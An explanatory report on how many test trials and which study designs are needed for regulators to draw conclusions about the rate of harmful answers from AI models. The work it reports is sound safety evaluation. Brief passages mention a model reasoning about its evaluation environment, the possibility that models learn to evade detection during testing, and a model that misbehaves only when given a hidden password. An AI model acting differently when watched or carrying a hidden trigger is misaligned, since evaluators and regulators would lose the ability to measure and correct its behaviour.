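# Sample sizes and study designs for regulatory conclusions about AI model safety

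## What regulators conclude from safety tests, and the statistics they need

AI companies and some governments test new AI models for dangerous behaviour before and after release. They check, for instance, whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent or help someone break into a computer network. A *regulatory conclusion* is a finding that an authority, or a developer under a legal duty, acts on by releasing the model, restricting it, requiring safeguards or withdrawing it. Any such conclusion rests on a sample, because a popular model receives far more requests than testers can try. They have to infer from a few hundred or a few thousand answers how the model will respond to the rest.

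Suppose a tester sends a model 520 harmful requests, the model refuses them all, and an official must decide whether it is safe to release. This is a realistic test size, since AdvBench, one of the most cited public sets of harmful requests, has 520. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, at 95% confidence, such a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.57% of requests of this kind, or about one in 174. That may be good enough for insults but is much less reassuring for biological weapons, because a model that gave a harmful answer once in every 1,000 requests would pass the same test 59.4% of the time. If one in 1,000 is too many, such a pass is a *false clearance*, a clean result for a model whose true rate of harm is unacceptable.

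"Safe to release" can mean at least four things here, and the 520 refusals bear on them very unequally.

### Four claims the official might want to make

An *upper-bound claim* is a claim that the *harm rate* is below a stated value. The harm rate is the share of trials (independent tests) in which the model shows the harmful behaviour under a stated scoring rule. The 520 refusals suit this kind of claim best. Supporting one requires testing one model on enough requests of the right kind, with a tolerance fixed beforehand. Even a very small test can be enough if the tolerance is loose. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on automated AI evaluation, an evaluation procedure raised no false alarms on 20 components in a control run. The 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate was therefore 13.9%, which met the preset tolerance of 20%.

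Often, though, the model under review is meant to replace one already in use, and the regulator needs to know whether the new one is worse. A *non-inferiority claim* is the claim that a new version is not worse than an earlier one by more than a stated margin. The 520 refusals cannot support such a claim alone, because they contain no information about the earlier version. The tester has to run both versions under the same conditions and estimate the difference between them. Kaur points out that this is usually harder, because a test set can be large enough to bound one model's harm rate but far too small to compare two.

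*Uplift* is the gain in what people can do with a model compared with what they can do without it. Testing a model on a set of prompts doesn't measure uplift, because no people take part. A model that refuses 520 blunt requests might still help someone who splits a plan into innocent-looking questions, and a model that answers them might add nothing to what a search engine already offers. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which came out of a workshop at the Georgetown University research centre, gives the example of a hacker, whose gain depends on prior expertise, how they use the model and the network they attack. A test of the model alone leaves out the network. To measure uplift, a study has to give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups achieve.

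The last is the *existence claim*, that a model can produce a harmful behaviour at all. One reproduced case establishes it, so how well the testers search matters much more than the sample size. If a skilled tester gets working instructions for a weapon out of the model on the 521st attempt, the claim holds even if the first 520 attempts failed. If every attempt fails, the claim remains open, because a model that rarely produces the behaviour is almost as likely to give that result as one that cannot produce it. A reproduced case can justify a restriction, but it does not show how common the harm is. CSET observes that people often treat a test for potential failures as a guarantee of safety, which amounts to reading a failed search as an upper bound on the harm rate.

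### The studies, and who runs them

The cheapest kind of study uses a fixed test set. Testers send the same requests to each model, and people or another model score the answers. Kaur examined eight widely used sets, which have between 250 and 2,100 items and do not all measure the same thing. XSTest, the smallest, includes 250 harmless requests and checks whether a model refuses too much.

In red teaming, testers play the attacker. The term comes from military war games by way of cybersecurity, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines it as structured testing to find flaws, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. Expert red teamers try one approach, read the answer and adjust. In automated red teaming, software, often another AI model, generates the attacks. Both are good ways to find evidence for an existence claim. They support an upper-bound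 claim less easily, because a tester who chooses each question based on the last answer is not drawing a random sample. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines when the share of successful attacks counts as a measurement, quotes Anthropic describing red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can precede quantitative tests. Reporting is also uneven. Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, describe a gap between what testers write down and what people would need to improve the practice.

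Randomized trials with people measure uplift directly. They assign participants at random to work with or without the model, so the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. The remaining source of evidence is monitoring after release, in which developers and authorities watch real use and collect incident reports. Unlike tests before release, monitoring observes actual users, but it finds harm only after people have access to the model. CSET suggests a limited release to a small group as an intermediate step. Reporting may also become less voluntary in the United States, where President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

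Developers test their own models and bring in outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and the evaluation company Apollo Research. Most outside evaluators can access only the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which evaluators can also access a developer's live internal systems, and reports that METR ran the first pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documents that pilot, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

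The two most important government bodies here are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British institute dates from November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tests without safeguards measure what a model can do, but not how often the released product would do it.

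Access to unreleased models depends largely on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the British institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days.

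### Why the samples are small

Safety tests are limited partly by money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Larger tests also need more computing power, and some test materials are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that clients of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, wanted a harder hacking test built on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Experts are also scarce, and the British institute has to recruit them on salaries below those in the private sector.

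Testers may also have too little time. Some told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reach a cap on requests before they can run a large test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the British institute had three working days and CAISI had a week to test Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It also reports that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments would have taken too long to develop. miclchen compiled this list from developers' documents with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it, so its figures are indicative.

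### What a small sample can hide

If a model gives a harmful answer to exactly one request in 100, and many testers each send it 100 randomly chosen requests, about 37% of the testers will see no harmful answer, 37% will see one, and 26% will see two or more. Their results vary even though the model is the same. This variation is due to *sampling error*, the difference between a sample and the truth due to chance, which shrinks as samples grow.

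A *confidence interval* measures that uncertainty by giving the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The method for a 95% interval captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated studies. In 2023 Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led its model Claude 2 to give a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%, but by Kaur's calculation the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as one in 300 or as high as one in 32. When a test finds no failures, only the upper end of the range matters, so the 520 refusals yield a single figure, 0.57%.

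An official who acts on a sample can block an acceptable model (a false alarm) or pass a dangerous one (a false clearance). Suppose a harm rate of 0.1% is acceptable, 1% is not, and the official blocks any model that gives even one harmful answer in 520. A model with a 1% harm rate then passes only about once in 200 tests, but the same rule blocks 41% of models with a 0.1% rate. If the official instead allows up to two harmful answers, false alarms drop below 2% and false clearances rise to 11%. For a given kind of test, changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a larger sample.

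*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Suppose a developer has halved a model's harm rate, from 1% to 0.5%, and tests the old and new versions on 520 requests each. The old version would be expected to give about five harmful answers and the new one about three, a difference that chance could easily create or hide. Kaur calculates the power of this comparison as 22.6%, so the test would miss a real halving more than three times in four. To reach 80%, a common target, the developer would need about 3,679 requests per version. None of the eight test sets in Kaur's audit reaches 80% power for this comparison.

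Researchers have traditionally worried more about false alarms than about misses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that studies of dangerous uplift should reverse this priority, because missing a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The argument is sound where the harm is catastrophic, but following the recommendation would require larger studies, and the field already struggles to run small ones.

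Low power is most harmful when someone reads "no significant difference" as "no difference". An ordinary *superiority test* is used to check whether the data rule out that two models are equally good. A *non-inferiority test* is used to check whether the data rule out that the new version is worse by at least a given margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and the old version gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 requests while the new one gives 24. The difference is 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 points better to 1.7 points worse. This is not significant in a superiority test, and a careless report would say that the update changed nothing. But the interval extends past the one-point margin, so the new version does not pass the non-inferiority test. With the same rates on 5,000 requests each, the interval runs from 0.17 points better to 0.97 points worse, and the new version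 passes. For uplift studies, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a similar test, the equivalence test, which requires the whole plausible range of differences to lie inside limits set in advance.

All of these remedies add data, and they assume that the data are of the right kind. *Bias* is a systematic difference between the sample and the use that matters, and more data of the same sort will not remove it. Imagine a model that refuses every harmful request in English but complies with one in ten in another language, which accounts for a fifth of the harmful requests it receives in real use. Its true harm rate is 2%. If it refuses all 520 requests in an English test, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, which is below the true rate. A test ten times as large with the same result lowers the bound to 0.06%, which is more precise but further from the truth. The example is plausible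 because most testing is limited to English, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*.

A model can also bias results by behaving differently when it detects a test. In its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed the model reasoning extensively about its evaluation environment. METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. It believes traditional testing before release cannot settle this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

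## How many clean tests show that a harmful behaviour is rare

The figures for the 520 refusals come from one formula. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects another, each answer is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If the official would consider the rate p unacceptable, this is the probability of a false clearance. For a harm rate of one in 1,000, it is 0.999^520, which gives the earlier figure of 59.4%.

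The upper bound at 95% confidence is the highest harm rate, p, at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance. The tester finds it by setting the same formula, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.57% for 520 trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n for any test of more than about 30 trials. This shortcut is the *rule of three*, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published in 1983.

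*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applies Hanley and Lippman-Hand's rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk of such an outcome still ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The highest bound corresponds to a series of about 25 patients, which is too few to show much about safety.

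Solving for n gives the number of clean trials a tester needs, which grows about ten times for each tenfold drop in the unacceptable rate. To keep the chance of false clearance below 5%, a tester needs 299 clean trials if the unacceptable rate is one in 100, 2,995 if it is one in 1,000, and 29,956 if it is one in 10,000.

These figures come from one-sided 95% bounds, which put the whole 5% error allowance at the upper end of the range. Some testers use a two-sided interval, which puts only 2.5% there. This raises the bound for 520 clean trials to 0.71%, and showing that a rate is below 1% then takes 368 clean trials instead of 299. Either convention is defensible, but a developer who quotes a bound should state which one they used.

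### What the 95% refers to

The formula gives the chance that a model with a harm rate of exactly 0.57% would produce a clean result. It doesn't show a 95% probability that the tested model's harm rate is below 0.57%. To calculate how probable that is, the official also needs a *prior*, a statement of how likely each harm rate seemed before the test.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that ignoring the prior throws away useful knowledge. They take an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which an established dye for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients and a new dye has caused none in 167. Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old one. But consider a doctor who expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and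 was 95% sure beforehand that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 clean cases, this doctor's best estimate would be 0.022%, and the doctor could be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

Most of the gap between 1.8% and 0.11% comes from the doctor's expectations, since the 167 patients are the same in both calculations. Relying on those expectations is reasonable for a dye that resembles its predecessor. A developer could likewise argue that a new model resembles the last one, but the regulator often wants to find out whether it does.

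There is also no neutral prior to use instead. Winkler and colleagues compare several priors that statisticians use to express ignorance, and after 20 clean trials the resulting 95% upper limits on the rate range from almost zero to 13.3%. One common choice treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. An official who starts with that prior and sees 520 clean trials should expect only about an even chance that the next 520 will all be clean.

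They also warn against using the upper bound as a best estimate. One author's daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate, so the upper bound made the positive result easier to dismiss. Similarly, if officials use the upper bound for the false-positive rate of an AI model that scores test answers, they could be too quick to discount the harmful answers it flags.

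### How far a clean result should move an official

A *likelihood ratio* measures how far the evidence should shift the prior, so it can be calculated without choosing one. It is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean test, Kaur writes it as [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n, where p_u is the unsafe rate and p_s the acceptable one. The official multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio.

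If a rate of one harmful answer in 1,000 is unsafe and half that rate is acceptable, a model with the unsafe rate is 0.77 times as likely to pass 520 trials cleanly as one with the acceptable rate. An official who began at even odds would therefore still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44%. If the unsafe rate is instead one in 100, and the acceptable rate is still half of it, the same clean test lowers that chance to 7%. The table applies Kaur's formulas to a test of 520 requests, with the acceptable rate set at half the unsafe one.

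| Unsafe harm rate | Chance that an unsafe model passes cleanly | Odds after no harmful answers | Odds after one harmful answer | Clean trials that cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | × 0.997 | × 1.99 | 460,514 |

As the harm gets rarer, a clean result comes close to providing no evidence, while a single harmful answer comes close to doubling the odds. The two results are equally strong evidence at a rate of about one in 750. Below that rate, one harmful answer should change the official's view more than a clean result would. At one in 10,000, the effect should be 26 times as large on Kaur's scale.

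Above that rate, a test with no harmful answers carries more weight than a test with one. Kaur calculates that it carries 1.4 times as much at a rate of one in 100. However, both results are reassuring at one in 100, because an unsafe model would give about five harmful answers in 520 and an acceptable model would give two or three. Even a single harmful answer is fewer than expected from either.

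Kaur also applies the formula to the case where no tester can run more than 100,000 independent trials. If a harm is rarer than about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds. For harms this rare, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the test set and look for another kind of evidence. It is not known whether any category of weapons help is that rare, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

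The evidence weakens gradually around the boundary, and the boundary's position depends on what the official chooses. If a tester can run a million trials, the boundary moves to one in 720,000. If the official wants to cut the odds tenfold, perhaps because a mistake would do serious harm, the boundary is only about one in 22,000 with 100,000 trials. Defining "acceptable" as a tenth of the unsafe rate instead of half reduces the number of trials needed to cut the odds tenfold at one in 1,000 from 4,602 to about 2,560.

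### Where the public test sets fall

In Kaur's audit of eight public test sets, seven have the 299 items needed to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5% when its harm rate is one in 100. None is large enough to do so when the rate is one in 1,000. A model with that lower rate would be cleared 12% of the time on SafetyBench, the largest set at 2,100 items, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313.

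The test sets do worse at comparing two models. Their statistical power to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench. For a harm with a rate of 8%, half of the sets have adequate power.

The audit uses only the number of items in each set and assumed harm rates. It therefore gives an upper limit on what a set of that size could show, and doesn't assess the quality of the questions. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so a perfect score on it would not bound the rate of harmful answers to open requests. Incomplete reporting is another obstacle. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. Without the number of trials, an outsider can't apply even the rule of three.

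All of these calculations assume that trials are independent. Requests written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 520 of them may be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent ones. The calculations also assume a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule counts more answers as harmful, which raises the measured rate and can make a harm frequent enough for a test to detect. Finally, they assume a fixed set of requests, but an expert red teamer may learn more from one attempt than from thousands of fixed requests. Kaur accepts that the boundary would move if someone found a method whose resource requirements grew more slowly than the rarity of the harm.

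### Allowing for a few failures, and stopping early

A test that allows no harmful answers needs the fewest trials, but it also fails many models that meet the limit. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates the sample sizes for showing that a system rates critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time. Under the two-sided convention, 368 trials without an error are enough. But a system with a true error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would complete 368 trials without an error only 48% of the time. To give that system an 80% chance of passing, the test needs 720 trials, with up to two errors allowed. If the true rate is 0.5%, it needs 2,470 trials. The number of trials needed therefore depends on both the limit and how far below it the developer expects the model's error rate to be.

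*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, a 2026 workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, describes a test for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The test assumes that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at or above a threshold rate, and rejects that assumption only if so few successes would be improbable at the threshold. With zero successes, this gives the same answer as the upper bound, but the test also handles one or more successes. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The same data could still support a weaker claim with a higher threshold.

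They also propose the *sequential probability ratio test*, in which the tester updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose that one harmful answer in 100 is unacceptable, one in 1,000 is acceptable, and the official wants to limit the chance of each kind of error to 5%. A test with a fixed length of 628 trials meets this standard if it passes models that give at most two harmful answers.

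In the sequential version, each clean answer multiplies the ratio by 0.991 and each harmful answer multiplies it by 10. The tester clears the model if the ratio falls to 1/20 and blocks it if the ratio reaches 20. A model that gives no harmful answers passes after 332 trials. For each harmful answer, it needs about 254 more clean ones to pass, and the tester blocks it if it gives two harmful answers within the first 179 trials. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 takes about 420 trials on average, a third fewer than the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report similar savings, of up to 40% on average when the capability is truly absent.

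Sequential testing saves trials, but only to a limited extent. Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer still takes ten times as many trials, and a model that never fails still needs slightly more than the 299 trials of the simplest fixed test. The tester also has to choose the stopping rule in advance. Someone who runs an ordinary fixed test and stops whenever the results look good will clear unsafe models more often than the stated 5%.

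Testing many capabilities adds another source of error. If a model is unsafe in ten independent respects and each test has a 5% chance of missing the problem, the chance that at least one test misses is 40%. The *Bonferroni correction*, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this setting, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests can then have at most a 0.5% chance of missing a problem, so ruling out a harmful behaviour rate of one in 100 takes 528 clean trials instead of 299. Their other correction, named after Simes, ranks the results by strength and is less strict.

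An official needs to correct for multiple tests if the developer will publish ten separate claims of safety. If the official will release the model only when it passes all ten tests, the ordinary 5% standard is enough, because a model that is unsafe in any one respect has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it. The disadvantage is that an acceptable model is more likely to be rejected, because it has ten chances to fail.

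### How rare is rare enough

The number of clean tests needed depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 100,000 requests of a dangerous kind, and receives 10 million such requests over its lifetime. It will give about 100 harmful answers. A test of 520 requests would almost certainly miss the problem, and its upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers would be compatible with about 57,000 harmful answers over the model's lifetime.

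To show with 95% confidence that 10 million requests will produce fewer than one harmful answer on average, a tester would need about 30 million clean trials, because the rule of three requires a test about three times as large as the use it covers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller case, in which a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces about one harmful output a day on average. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) extends the argument to more than a billion users running AI agents at once, where even one-in-a-billion failures would occur regularly. Only requests that could lead to the harm count towards these totals, so a regulator needs to estimate how many such requests there will be before choosing a tolerable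 rate.

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common target for life-critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single machine. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of such software. They also found that models that predict reliability from how quickly testers find and fix faults did not remove the need for excessive testing.

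Butler and Finelli also looked at systems that run several separately written programs to guard against faults in any one of them. The calculation behind these systems assumes that the programs fail independently. The same assumption matters when AI developers put a filter behind a model's own refusals. If each layer misses one dangerous request in 1,000, the pair misses one in a million only if requests that fool the model are no more likely than others to fool the filter. A cleverly disguised request might well fool both, and checking that it doesn't requires measuring joint failures, which are hard to test for because they are so rare.

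Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* addressed the same problem in 1993, and safety standards later addressed it too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

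Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

Language models are easier to test than cars because many copies can run at once. If the developer lifts its cap on requests, 30,000 trials may take only hours. That many clean trials can show that a harm rate is below about one in 10,000, but they don't help much with a harm that must not happen even once in 10 million requests.

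### Forecasting from near misses

A count of harmful answers treats two refusals the same, even if the model was a thousand times more likely to comply with one request than with the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to forecast failures that a test is too small to reveal. They estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model would show the behaviour if sent that exact request, and then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows.

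The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as floods and record temperatures. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises through the highest values. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

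Suppose the most dangerous request in a typical batch of 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous in a batch of 1,000 has one of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If this trend continues, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in batch size, to 10^−4.5 for 10,000 requests and about 10^−3.4 for 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have been clean, but the most dangerous of 100,000 requests is forecast to elicit the harmful behaviour about once in every 2,400 attempts.

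To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. But some of the misses were large, and the typical error across all settings was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most dangerous ten, had a typical error of a factor of about 250.

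Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Its typical error was only a factor of 1.5, but it used 10,000 requests in total and so tested a shorter extrapolation.

These results are good enough to warn a developer that a test that has been clean so far will soon show the harmful behaviour, but they do not support an upper-bound claim. The forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, and they had no margin of error, which Jones and colleagues list as future work. Each forecast rests on ten points, so a different sample of requests can change it considerably.

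Extrapolation also fails if real users behave differently from the testers. The experiments drew test requests and later requests from the same source, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The experiments also extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many requests as they tested, and going from 1,000 test requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. A different kind of failure may appear at that scale. For example, if a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular password, ordinary requests may not reveal this, and the line fitted to them will not predict it.

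*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself so that forecasts of its highest risk scores become more accurate. This could help regulators, as long as the risk score still measures danger after the developer has trained the model on it.

### Making rare answers common

Forecasting depends on good estimates of elicitation probabilities, and measuring these by repetition takes many samples. A single attempt per request can miss much of the harmful behaviour. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models with downloadable weights. When each model gave only its most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B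 looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B with one answer per request, but worse after 1,000 samples per request.

Angell and colleagues address this with *importance sampling*, which statisticians have long used for rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it often gives harmful answers, then weight each sampled answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Averaging these failure counts over all the samples estimates the original model's harm rate for that request. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

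This loosens Kaur's limit, which applies to independent draws from the model itself, but it gives the harm rate for only one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues reworded the requests without trying to trick the model, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A precise figure for a single wording is therefore weak evidence of what users will encounter.

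To address this, they estimated the probability for 7,725 rewordings and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases in the rest. The predictions were reliable. However, the rewordings all came from 309 questions and the team split them at random, so most questions probably had versions in both groups. That made the task easier than predicting how a model will respond to a question nobody has thought of.

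Importance sampling can also fail without any obvious sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes how this can happen when the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer that the original model does produce. The few examples that turn up receive very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. If none turn up, the estimate is too low, even though the tester has collected many harmful answers of other kinds.

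In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version, and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) looks for rare failures among the model's internal states. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator who can only send requests and read the answers still needs about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a harm rate of one in 10,000.

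## What counts as one trial, and how to compare two models

Those 30,000 trials would have to be independent, and requests written from the same template are not. People who build test sets tend to write a few dozen basic requests and then many versions of each, so most prompts closely resemble some of the others.

### Prompts that succeed or fail together

Prompts from the same family can partly repeat one another, as can interviews with several people from one village. Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if all the prompts in a family always give the same result. With m prompts per family, this overlap multiplies the variance of the measured harm rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the *design effect*. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives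 the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

Kaur gives the example of 25 prompts per family with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent ones. If the tester spread the 1,000 prompts over 200 families of five, they would count as 714. Writing more versions of the original 40 requests helps much less. With 100 versions of each, the 4,000 prompts would count as 367, and no number of versions could raise the total above 400.

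The result depends heavily on ρ, which varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two capability tests. It was 0.74 for school maths problems generated from templates, but only 0.037 for programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from. A set of 1,000 harmful prompts in families of 25 would count as 53 independent prompts if those within each family were as alike as the maths problems, and as 530 if they were as varied as the programming tasks.

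Testers who ignore the grouping report intervals that are too narrow. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from only ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended *clustered standard errors*, which use the test's own results to measure how closely scores on questions in the same group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

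This remedy needs many groups. Qiu tried a similar method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two software projects, and never with one project. If the model refuses every prompt in a safety test, the results contain no information about which prompts fail together, so the tester has to get ρ from another source.

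One option is to estimate the loss of precision from earlier models. In Qiu's programming test, the public results of ten earlier systems predicted this loss to within 3% for a typical new system, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. Results from three earlier systems predicted it nearly as well. For harmful requests, a tester could use older or less guarded models that fail often enough to show the pattern. The estimate would still be approximate, since ρ in the programming test ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most systems.

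The effective sample size is also only a rough guide when failures are rare. Kaur advises testers to use a method such as the *beta-binomial model*, which gives each family its own harm rate, rather than put a figure such as 294 into the exact formula for an upper bound. For 1,000 clean answers from 40 families with ρ at 0.1, the 95% upper bound is 0.3% if the tester wrongly assumes independence, about 0.6% under the beta-binomial model and 1.0% if the tester treats the answers as 294 independent trials. Using 294 is cautious here, but it would fail some acceptable models.

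### Several answers to one prompt

Language models answer with some randomness, so testers often send each prompt more than once. In the 2023 test of Claude 2 where 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, Anthropic sampled and scored five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. The result counts prompts rather than responses, so, as Kaur points out, a reader can't recover the harm rate per response. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

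The rate per response describes what happens to a user who asks once. The rate per prompt is closer to what someone can get by asking five times, which may matter more if the concern is a determined attacker. Both are reasonable to measure, but a tester who treats the 1,640 responses as independent trials will overstate the precision of the result. A trial can also be much larger than a single prompt. Kaur counts an expert's 100 attempts as one trial when each attempt is adapted to the previous answer.

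Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to differences between prompts and a part due to randomness in the answers to a given prompt. Sampling K answers per prompt divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example, where the prompts range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third compared with one answer, and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

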